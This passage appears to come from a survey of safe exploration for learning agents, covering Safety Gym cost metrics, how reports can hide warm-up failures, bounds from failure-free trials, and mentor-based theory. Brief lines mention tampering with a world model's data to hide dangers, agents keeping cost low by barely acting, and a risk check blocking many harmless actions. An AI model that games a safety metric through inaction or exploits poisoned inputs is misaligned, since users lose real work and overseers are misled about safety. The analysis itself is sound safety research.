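Zhao and colleagues also altered the predictions to see whether their content mattered. When they replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, one agent's safety score rose by 3.5 points, but its task completion fell by 10.5. The check still received the original risk judgement, so this result shows only that the explanation was not necessary for the safety gain. When they also reversed the judgement, the safety score reached 90, but task completion fell to 14, probably because the check blocked so many harmless actions.

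In another test, the agent received the result of trying each action in a separate copy of the environment instead of a prediction. It scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as with predictions, and still broke rules later in its tasks. Knowing an action's immediate result is evidently not enough if the agent then decides poorly.

### Where the errors enter

Wang and colleagues sort failures by the stage at which something first goes wrong: observations, memory, predicted dynamics, evaluation and planning, action, or feedback. A collision outside the camera's view is an observation failure, while a glass that shatters too early is a failure of predicted dynamics. If an agent ignores a correct warning, the failure is in planning. Better pretraining could improve the predicted dynamics, but it can't widen the camera's view or make the agent act on a warning.

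Calibration is another weakness. SafeDojo's safety head ranked movements by risk well, giving a movement with contact a higher probability than one without in 91% to 97% of comparisons on new data. Halving all its probabilities would not change this figure but would halve the predicted cost, so a policy that exceeds the budget could pass.

A pretrained model used as both agent and predictor may make the same mistake in both roles. Zhao and colleagues used one model for both in their main tests. When they paired one agent with a different predictor, the compulsory check still raised the agent's safety score, but by less than when the agent's own model made the predictions, so a different predictor is not necessarily better.

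Deliberate tampering with a world model's training data or inputs can also make it hide a danger or mislead the agent.

These weaknesses matter least when the model only suggests hazards for people to investigate, as in DeepMind's tests. A false alarm wastes some time, and people can still look for hazards the model missed. The risk is greater when a prediction decides whether an action goes ahead. In one of Zhao and colleagues' office tasks, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published its document without checking further.

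## How safety during learning is measured

Most safety results for agents that learn in imagination come from two sets of simulated tasks, Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 to provide a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid harmful mistakes while they learn. An agent can get a good score despite making such mistakes, depending on what researchers count and from what point in training.

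### The robots and their hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels that it must coordinate, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot can have the task of reaching a series of goals, pressing the right buttons or pushing a box to a target. Ray and colleagues placed five kinds of danger in their way:

- Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot should not enter. They have no physical effect on it.

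- Vases are small blocks that stand for fragile objects.

- Pillars are fixed obstacles.

- Gremlins are moving objects.

- Wrong buttons are buttons that the robot should not press at that moment.

Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels, from no dangers at level 0 to many at level 2. The layout changes at random in each episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one safe route.

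*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt these tasks and added more robots, more realistic camera images and tasks for several agents. Some of the new tasks involve other kinds of danger. For example, a running robot incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit, and a robot hand incurs one when a finger joint turns more than 10 degrees to either side.

### What a cost of 1 stands for

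In Safety Gym's standard tasks, the cost is 1 for each step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the usual budget is a total cost of 25, so a robot can act unsafely in 2.5% of its steps and still count as safe. Ray and colleagues used this budget in their experiments but left each system's designer to choose its budget. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. An agent that exactly met the budget throughout training would have 250,000 unsafe steps in the shorter run and 2.5 million in the longer one.

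The cost measures time spent in violation, not damage. A robot can use up the whole budget by staying in one hazard circle for 25 steps or by hitting 25 vases for one step each. A step in which the robot touches a vase while inside a hazard circle also has a cost of 1. Ji and colleagues criticise this way of counting because a gentle nudge and a hard collision get the same cost. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists eight hazards and one vase for level 1, and hitting that vase adds no cost.

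These violations are far from catastrophic, since the episode continues after each one and the next episode starts with a fresh layout and an undamaged robot. Ray and colleagues describe the tasks as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them. A total of 10,000 units might mean 10,000 steps inside a painted circle, whereas a single unit for the delivery robot is a fall from the platform. The totals are useful for comparing two algorithms on the same task, but nobody can convert them into a number of serious accidents.

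### Four ways to keep score

The most common measure is the final episode cost. Researchers switch off learning, run the finished policy for a few test episodes and average the cost. Huang and colleagues averaged over ten episodes to get SafeDreamer's near-zero costs. This measure suits someone who will only use the finished robot, but it excludes everything that happened during learning.

Final cost can also be an unreliable measure. Ji and colleagues compared two implementations of a Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on the level 1 goal task with the Point robot. One had a final cost of about 38 and the other about 19, so only the second stayed within a budget of 25.

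Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate as well:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{number of training steps}}$$

If episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost budget is 25, the average training episode is within budget when the cost rate $\rho_c$ is at most 0.025. The rate counts every unsafe step, including those the budget allows, and makes runs of different lengths easier to compare. But Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run can have a low rate despite a bad start. The rate also doesn't show how much cost varies between episodes. An agent whose episodes alternate between costs of 0 and 50 has the same rate as one that always incurs 25.

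"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports both final cost and cost rate, and the two measures differ widely. Averaged over all 18 tasks with dangers, the final policies of the Lagrangian version of PPO exceeded the cost budget by 2.6% of the amount that ordinary PPO's did, while its cost rate over training was 24.5% of ordinary PPO's. Part of the gap arises because the cost rate includes costs within the budget, but the final figure also leaves out the violations that the agent needed in order to learn.

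Some earlier papers, including the one by Saunders and colleagues on human intervention, counted total failures over all of training. This seems the best measure for irreversible harm, because later safe trips do not undo a death. But a total is hard to interpret without the number of trips, and an agent can keep it low by doing very little.

Wendl and colleagues report the largest cost at any point in training, which shows whether SOOPER ever went over its budget. They estimate each cost by averaging over a batch of 128 trajectories. Averaging suits a budget on expected cost, but it can hide a very bad episode. If one trajectory had a cost of 1,000 and the other 127 had none, the batch average would be about 8, within a budget of 25.

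### Two robots that swap places

Suppose two delivery robots learn on identical platforms and earn the same reward. Robot A falls on every second trip for its first 200 trips and never again. Robot B falls on exactly one trip in every hundred throughout.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of the final 100 trips | 0 | 0.01 |
| Falls in the first 1,000 trips | 100 | 10 |
| Falls in 20,000 trips | 100 | 200 |
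| Cost per trip over 1,000 trips | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Cost per trip over 20,000 trips | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Largest cost of a single trip | 1 | 1 |
| Highest average over any 100 trips | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Robot A has the better final policy. Robot B has fewer total falls and a lower cost per trip if training stops after 1,000 trips, but more falls and a higher cost per trip if it stops after 20,000. The two robots are equal on both measures at 10,000 trips. The largest cost of a single trip is the same for both because no trip can contain more than one fall. Robot B does better on the highest average over 100 trips, and only Robot B stayed within the budget of 0.05 throughout.

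The right choice depends on the consequences of a fall. If someone only has to pick the robot up, Robot A is the better choice for a long working life. If each fall destroys a robot, Robot A destroys a hundred machines before it becomes useful. If a fall could kill a person below, neither robot is acceptable, even though both finish well within the budget.

### What a clean record proves

A robot that has never failed may still have a substantial failure rate. If the true probability of failure is $p$ on every trip, the chance of $n$ independent trips without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

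$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot completes 300 trips without a fall, the result supports only the claim that it falls on fewer than 1% of trips. With any higher fall rate, 300 trips in a row without a fall would happen less than one time in twenty. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million trips without a fall, which is more than eleven years of continuous driving at two minutes per trip. A single fall in 300 trips raises the upper bound on the fall rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

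A finished policy is usually tested on only ten episodes. Even if all ten pass without a violation, the exact upper bound on the violation rate is 26%, so the policy could still commit a violation in about one episode in four.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. Three hundred trips on a dry floor provide no evidence about trips on a wet one. Researchers also cannot treat the 1,000 steps of an episode as 1,000 independent trials, because consecutive steps occur in nearly the same situation.

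Imagined trips take little enough compute to run by the million, but they test the policy only against falls as the model predicts them. Wang and colleagues note that the value of such evidence depends on how independent the model is of the system under test, and on whether it covers the conditions of use. That independence is about as low as it can be when the policy was trained inside the same world model.

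### When the policy keeps changing

During learning, the 3/n bound is weaker still because each update produces a new policy. Suppose the robot updates its policy after every trip and completes 300 trips without a fall. The 1% bound applies to the average failure rate of the 300 policies it has used. The newest policy has made only one of those trips, so the upper bound on its own failure rate is 95%.

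The real risk is probably much lower, because each policy usually resembles the one before. But that resemblance is an assumption about the learning algorithm, and policies can get much worse within a few updates, as in Kieto's battle game.

Developers can get a meaningful bound on a policy's failure rate by freezing the policy and testing it on new trips. If they chose the policy because it had no failures in earlier tests, they can't also use those tests as evidence that it is safe. For example, if they test 20 policies for 100 trips each, and each policy has a 1% chance of failing on any trip, about seven will have no failures by luck alone.

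A mathematical guarantee can support a claim of a much lower failure rate than testing alone can, with far fewer trials, provided its assumptions hold. A few hundred trials without a failure do little to confirm those assumptions, because a model that omits a rare danger would usually produce the same record.

### Failures that nobody counts

If the developers of Robot A exclude its first 200 trips as a warm-up, its record improves to 19,800 trips with no falls, even though the robot itself is the same.

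Warm-up periods are short compared with the rest of training, but they may contain most of the harm. ActSafe's warm-up, for instance, lasted 200,000 steps. If an agent with a warm-up of that length trained for 5 million steps in total, and incurred 50 units of harm per episode during the warm-up and 1 unit per episode afterwards, most of the harm would occur during the warm-up. The figure of 50 is close to the 48 that Ji and colleagues measured for ordinary PPO on the level 1 goal task with the Point robot.

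| Phase | Steps | Total cost | Cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 200,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Counted training | 4,800,000 | 4,800 | 1 |
| Everything | 5,000,000 | 14,800 | 3 |

The warm-up takes up 4% of the steps but accounts for about two-thirds of the cost. Leaving it out reduces the reported cost to about a third of the actual total, which makes the agent look safer than it was.

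Failure counts can also leave out accidents that happened while the initial data was being collected. Dyna-SAuR's counts exclude its unprotected data collection, and one of SOOPER's fallback policies is based on recordings made before SOOPER began to learn. Human demonstrations can contain accidents too, and Rahtz and colleagues did include those in their count for ReQueST.

Failures during tuning are easy to overlook. Ray and colleagues adjusted each algorithm's settings by hand until it performed reasonably well, which is normal practice in simulation. On a physical robot, every discarded attempt would be another training run with its own failures. Test episodes would also involve real driving, so the robot could fail during those too.

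A count of safety violations during learning can reasonably leave out some events. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, and reusing recordings made for another purpose adds no new harm. Leaving out violations from the initial data collection can also be fair when comparing methods, if all of them start from the same data. But the comparison then shows only that an agent learned safely given that data, which is a weaker claim than that it learned safely from the beginning.

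### What a fair report would state

A fair report would first explain what one unit of cost represents and how severe the worst event was. For each phase, including demonstrations, warm-up, tuning and tests, it would give the number of failures, the number of real steps, and who or what was in control. It would give averages alongside the worst single episode, and show results for each training run separately so that averaging doesn't hide a disastrous run.

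Safety evaluations should report reward as well as cost, because an agent can keep its cost low while barely doing the task. In the level 2 goal task with Doggo, the Lagrangian version of PPO that Ji and colleagues tested had a final cost of exactly 0 but a reward of only 0.06, compared with 42 for ordinary PPO. Comparing each agent with a robot that stands still would make such cases obvious.

The report for Robot A could be short. Suppose a person first steered it through 50 demonstration trips, during which it fell twice, and its policy stopped changing after its 15,000th trip on its own. In total, the robot fell 102 times in 20,050 real trips, and every fall happened during the demonstrations or its first 200 trips on its own. Its final policy made 5,000 trips without a fall, which supports a failure rate below 0.06% on that platform and in those conditions.

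## What an agent must know before its first action

The demonstrations gave Robot A some knowledge of the edge before it first drove by itself. An agent that begins with no knowledge faces a problem that no learning algorithm is guaranteed to solve, with or without a world model.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the delivery robot's edge route crosses a panel that the robot has never driven on. In one world the panel holds, and the route safely earns 10 per trip. In another it gives way, and the fall destroys the robot. The argument that the robot cannot be both safe and sure of finding the best route has three premises:

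1. Some mistakes are irrecoverable.

2. Two worlds can agree on everything the agent has observed so far, while an untried action is fatal in one and the best choice in the other.

3. The agent has no other information about which world it is in.

The robot can cross the panel and risk destruction, or stay on the wide route permanently and perhaps miss the best policy. A world model doesn't help, because a model in which the panel is safe and one in which it destroys the robot fit the robot's records equally well. No number of imagined crossings would show which model is correct. The models in an ensemble might make different predictions about the panel, but that would only show that the robot doesn't know whether the panel is safe.

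If the robot cared only about total reward over a long life, it should cross only if the probability $p$ that the panel holds is above 0.6, because crossing earns $10p$ per trip on average and the wide route earns 6. The robot cannot determine $p$ from its records.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version with no safe option. The agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action $a$, but action $b$ leads to a state where it earns 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. If the agent takes $b$ first with probability $q$, it loses about $qT$ over $T$ steps in the first environment and $(1-q)T$ in the second, so it loses at least about $T/2$ in one of them.

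An option to do nothing does not remove the difficulty. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) let the agent abstain for a reward of 0. Acting always earns 1 in one of their worlds and $1 - Lx$ in the other, where $x$ is the distance from familiar situations and $L$ is a constant. If there are $T$ steps and every situation lies at distance $T$, an agent that acts even once loses at least $LT - 1$ in the bad world, while one that never acts loses $T$ in the good world. Both losses grow in proportion to the number of steps, and the agent learns nothing about what acting would have done by abstaining.

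### How the premises can fail

Much of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, for instance because the agent starts afresh after each episode. This is often unrealistic. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) gives the example of a batch chemical reactor, which operators can often reset only before irreversible reactions begin. Another way to avoid it is to compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that, by that standard, an agent stuck in a permanently terrible state counts as successful.

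A person can reverse some failures that the agent cannot. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and cannot get it back. The agent learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks a person for help if it enters one. In simulated control tasks, it needed fewer interventions than existing methods. The method saves human time, but it doesn't help with injuries that nobody can undo.

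Smoothness limits how much two worlds that have agreed so far can differ in new situations. If the reward for acting is $r_0$ in a familiar situation and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then it is at least $r_0 - Lx$ at distance $x$. With $r_0 = 1$ and $L = 0.5$, acting is harmless up to a distance of 2 and loses at most 0.5 at a distance of 3. Liaw and Plaut use this to design an agent that acts only within a trusted distance of familiar situations, and only where its data do not already show that acting is harmful. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. The bound on this loss worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it is mainly useful for simple problems.

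Risk is not smooth in this sense at a platform's edge, where one more centimetre can turn a safe trip into a fall. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case in medicine. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description of the data should treat the two as very different. But someone has to know about the jump to build such a description.

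Warning signs weaken the same premise. If a weak panel creaks before it breaks, the robot can observe a difference between the two worlds in time. A panel that breaks without warning gives it nothing to learn from, and even when a panel creaks, the robot must know what creaking means or learn it from milder failures. Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents could learn from such failures, as people learn from serious but non-fatal food poisoning, although their theory does not cover this.

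The remaining option is to give the agent information from elsewhere. Methods with safety guarantees do this explicitly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls safety without prior knowledge generally ill-posed, because nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the unknown dynamics. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* requires at least one control that is safe at the start, and describes this as realistic because robots and industrial processes normally start in safe conditions.

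For SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues represent prior knowledge as the set of models that are plausible before the first episode. This knowledge can consist of a simulator and a limit on how far reality may differ from it. If engineers set that limit too low, the safety guarantee may already be invalid before the robot moves.

### Why an agent that tries everything meets its traps

An agent with no prior knowledge could simply accept some risk in order to find the best policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show where this leads. They study agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that their expected future reward approaches the best still possible from their current position. The agent must achieve this in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, however far-fetched. The proof works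 as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries a certain sequence of actions 1,000 times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps returning.

2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the 1,001st attempt, and pays the maximum reward forever after it.

3. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it also stops after 1,000 attempts in the second. There it misses the maximum reward forever, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal.

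4. The agent must therefore keep trying every sequence. If one of them destroys it with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is about 0.005% after 10,000 attempts.

In their theorem, Cohen and colleagues assume that the real world never offers nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. They prove that any event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer has any recognisable opportunity to cause it. They call an agent that has lost the ability to destroy itself "incapacitated". They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

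The theorem does not specify when the disaster will occur, and it applies only to agents that must do well in every computable world. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and because he never tried it, he was not asymptotically optimal.

An ideal Bayesian agent, which weighs all possible worlds by their probability, may also stop exploring. In one example, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and another might start to give 1 at some unknown time. After a failed test at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the second action will never give a reward, so another test isn't worth the lost 0.5. Stopping seems sensible here, which suggests that the mistake is to demand optimal behaviour in every conceivable world.

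Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor that must be safe but doesn't have to be good at the task. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero. These results assume that the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers possible.

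### A pessimist with a mentor

The proof about traps relies on an imaginary world in which one more attempt leads to paradise. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, do the opposite. For any event that has never happened, they imagine a world that matches the real one until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever.

Their agent assigns a probability to each possible world model and updates these probabilities from experience. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case return across the selected models. It hands control to a mentor if the mentor might do much better, or if its own worst-case return is zero.

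As long as the event has not happened, the imaginary world predicts the agent's observations exactly as well as the true model does. Experience therefore cannot make it less plausible relative to the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps this world in its set, expects nothing after the event, and avoids causing it. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

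$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where $w_E$ is the initial probability of the imaginary world. With $w_E = 0.001$, a guarantee of 99% requires $\beta = 0.99999$.

Nobody has to define the catastrophe beforehand, which is an advantage over a cost function. But the agent's models must include the true world and a version of it in which the event eliminates all future reward. The theory also assumes that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum and that the policies the agent considers include the mentor's. The guarantee covers only events that have never happened before, and the mentor could still cause one. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is practical only with a very simple set of models. They prove that its probability of asking for help approaches zero, but give no upper limit on the number of requests.

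The agent does more than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails at random, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more often.

Both papers favour a mentor who acts over one who only vetoes the agent's proposals. A pilot may never perform a complicated and fatal manoeuvre, yet still fail to recognise it when a machine begins it. Vetoes like those in Saunders and colleagues' experiments interfere less with a competent agent, but they work only if the person recognises the danger in time.

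### How many questions are enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure an agent's chance of completing a run without catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. They want this chance to approach the mentor's as the run gets longer, while the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help falls to zero.

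They first prove that this is impossible in general, even with a perfect mentor. Suppose situations are spread evenly along a line with 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average. A question in one section reveals nothing about the others. Over a million steps, an agent that asks only 100 questions has to guess almost everywhere and is wrong about half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about

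$$e^{-500{,}000/40{,}000} = e^{-12.5}$$

or 4 in a million.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. The agent must also be able to transfer advice between similar situations. If the mentor recommended an action in one situation, the extra risk of taking it in another must grow no faster than in proportion to the distance between them.

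The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to predict the mentor's choice, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks for help whenever it has not received advice for its intended action in a similar enough situation, which limits the harm of each mistake.

With $n$ dimensions and $T$ steps, the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, a million steps in one dimension give a gap of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. In ten dimensions, the same formulas give a gap of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions, so they guarantee very little for a robot with a camera.

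The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this approach to agents that must also earn reward, in a world with irreversible actions and no resets. The reward the agent loses compared with the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps. Plaut and colleagues describe the agent as having no prior knowledge, but it knows the class of possible mentor policies and can measure how similar two situations are. They acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is an unsolved problem. Data recorded before the agent starts could greatly reduce the number of questions.

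Kosoy's agent needs to ask far fewer questions, but it relies on much stronger assumptions. The agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses about the world and its advisor, one of which is true. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action in every state. The agent acts alone only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor might take the action it is about to take. If the agent plans 16 times as far ahead, the bound on questions only doubles. The agent can also approach the best policy rather than just match its advisor.

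### Who took the risk in practice

Practical methods also put knowledge into the agent before it acts. Rahtz and colleagues write that other approaches to safe exploration have requirements such as a list of all unsafe states, a safe baseline policy, or a separate system that checks actions. They say their own method requires a person who can recognise when behaviour is unsafe or heading that way. But people also had to explore the arena to provide the world model's data.

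The table shows what some of the main methods started with, and who or what faced the danger of producing it.

| Method | Starting knowledge or data | Who or what faced the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear | A signal that a catastrophe has just happened | The learning agent, in simulation |
| MBHI | 100,000 frames of random actions and 3 to 5 hours of human supervision | A deliberately careless agent, in simulation |
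| ReQueST in 3D | 160 hours of human exploration and 10 hours of feedback | The contractors' simulated bodies |
| SafeDreamer | A cost signal and some random experience | The learning agent throughout training, in simulation |
| ActSafe with images | 200,000 warm-up steps | The agent during warm-up, in simulation |
| SOOPER on the race car | A fallback policy from a simulator or from 25,000 recorded steps | A simulated car, plus the real car for the recordings |
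| Dyna-SAuR | A definition of failure and 30,000 or 4 million recorded steps | A simple controller or partly trained agent, in simulation |
| Latent safety filter for sweets | Labelled images, including 150 recorded spills | A real robot arm and its sweets |
| SafeDojo in simulation | Collision-free demonstrations and 750 runs with collisions per four tasks | A simulated arm |

Most of the dangerous exploration in the table took place in simulators. But a simulator that includes the right hazards is itself prior knowledge, because someone had to know that a cart can run off its track before the agent could practise avoiding it. On a physical platform, random actions or a careless human driver would put a real machine at risk. In their theory, As and colleagues assume a safe starting policy instead of a warm-up, which leaves the question of risk to whoever produced that policy.

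### Fewer dangerous trials, or only earlier ones

One reading of the table is that imagination only moves dangerous trials to an earlier stage. The two-worlds argument supports this reading with respect to information, since imagined trips cannot reveal whether the panel holds. That knowledge has to come from a real trial, a person, or assumptions about how panels behave. A low failure count during learning may therefore mean that someone else had the accidents or that nobody counted them.

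But the number of dangerous trials can still drop sharply, because one set of data can support many imagined trials. Suppose the delivery robot falls twice while a person steers it to collect data, and the resulting model is good enough to train policies for five jobs on the same platform without further falls. A robot that learned each job separately and fell 100 times per job, as Robot A did, would fall 500 times.

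The experiments support a smaller reduction. ReQueST and SafeDojo each had at most a third as many unsafe events in training as a comparable learner without a world model. Most of the other methods in the table collected fresh data for each task, so their results do not show how much sharing a model across tasks would save.

A trial can also be safer when a person carries it out instead of the agent. A person collecting data can drive slowly, put up foam barriers and stop early, which an untrained agent would not know to do. People also know about past accidents that happened to others, and those who judged ReQueST's imagined scenes used that knowledge.

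If small amounts of damage are acceptable, the reduction in real failures from 500 to 2 therefore seems to be a real benefit, and it grows with every task that uses the same data. It lasts only while the data still describe the world. If someone resurfaces the platform, the robot can't tell from the old recordings whether the new floor grips, so it needs new information about braking. If even one failure is unacceptable, a reduction to 2 is not enough, and the robot has to get the information without a real failure.
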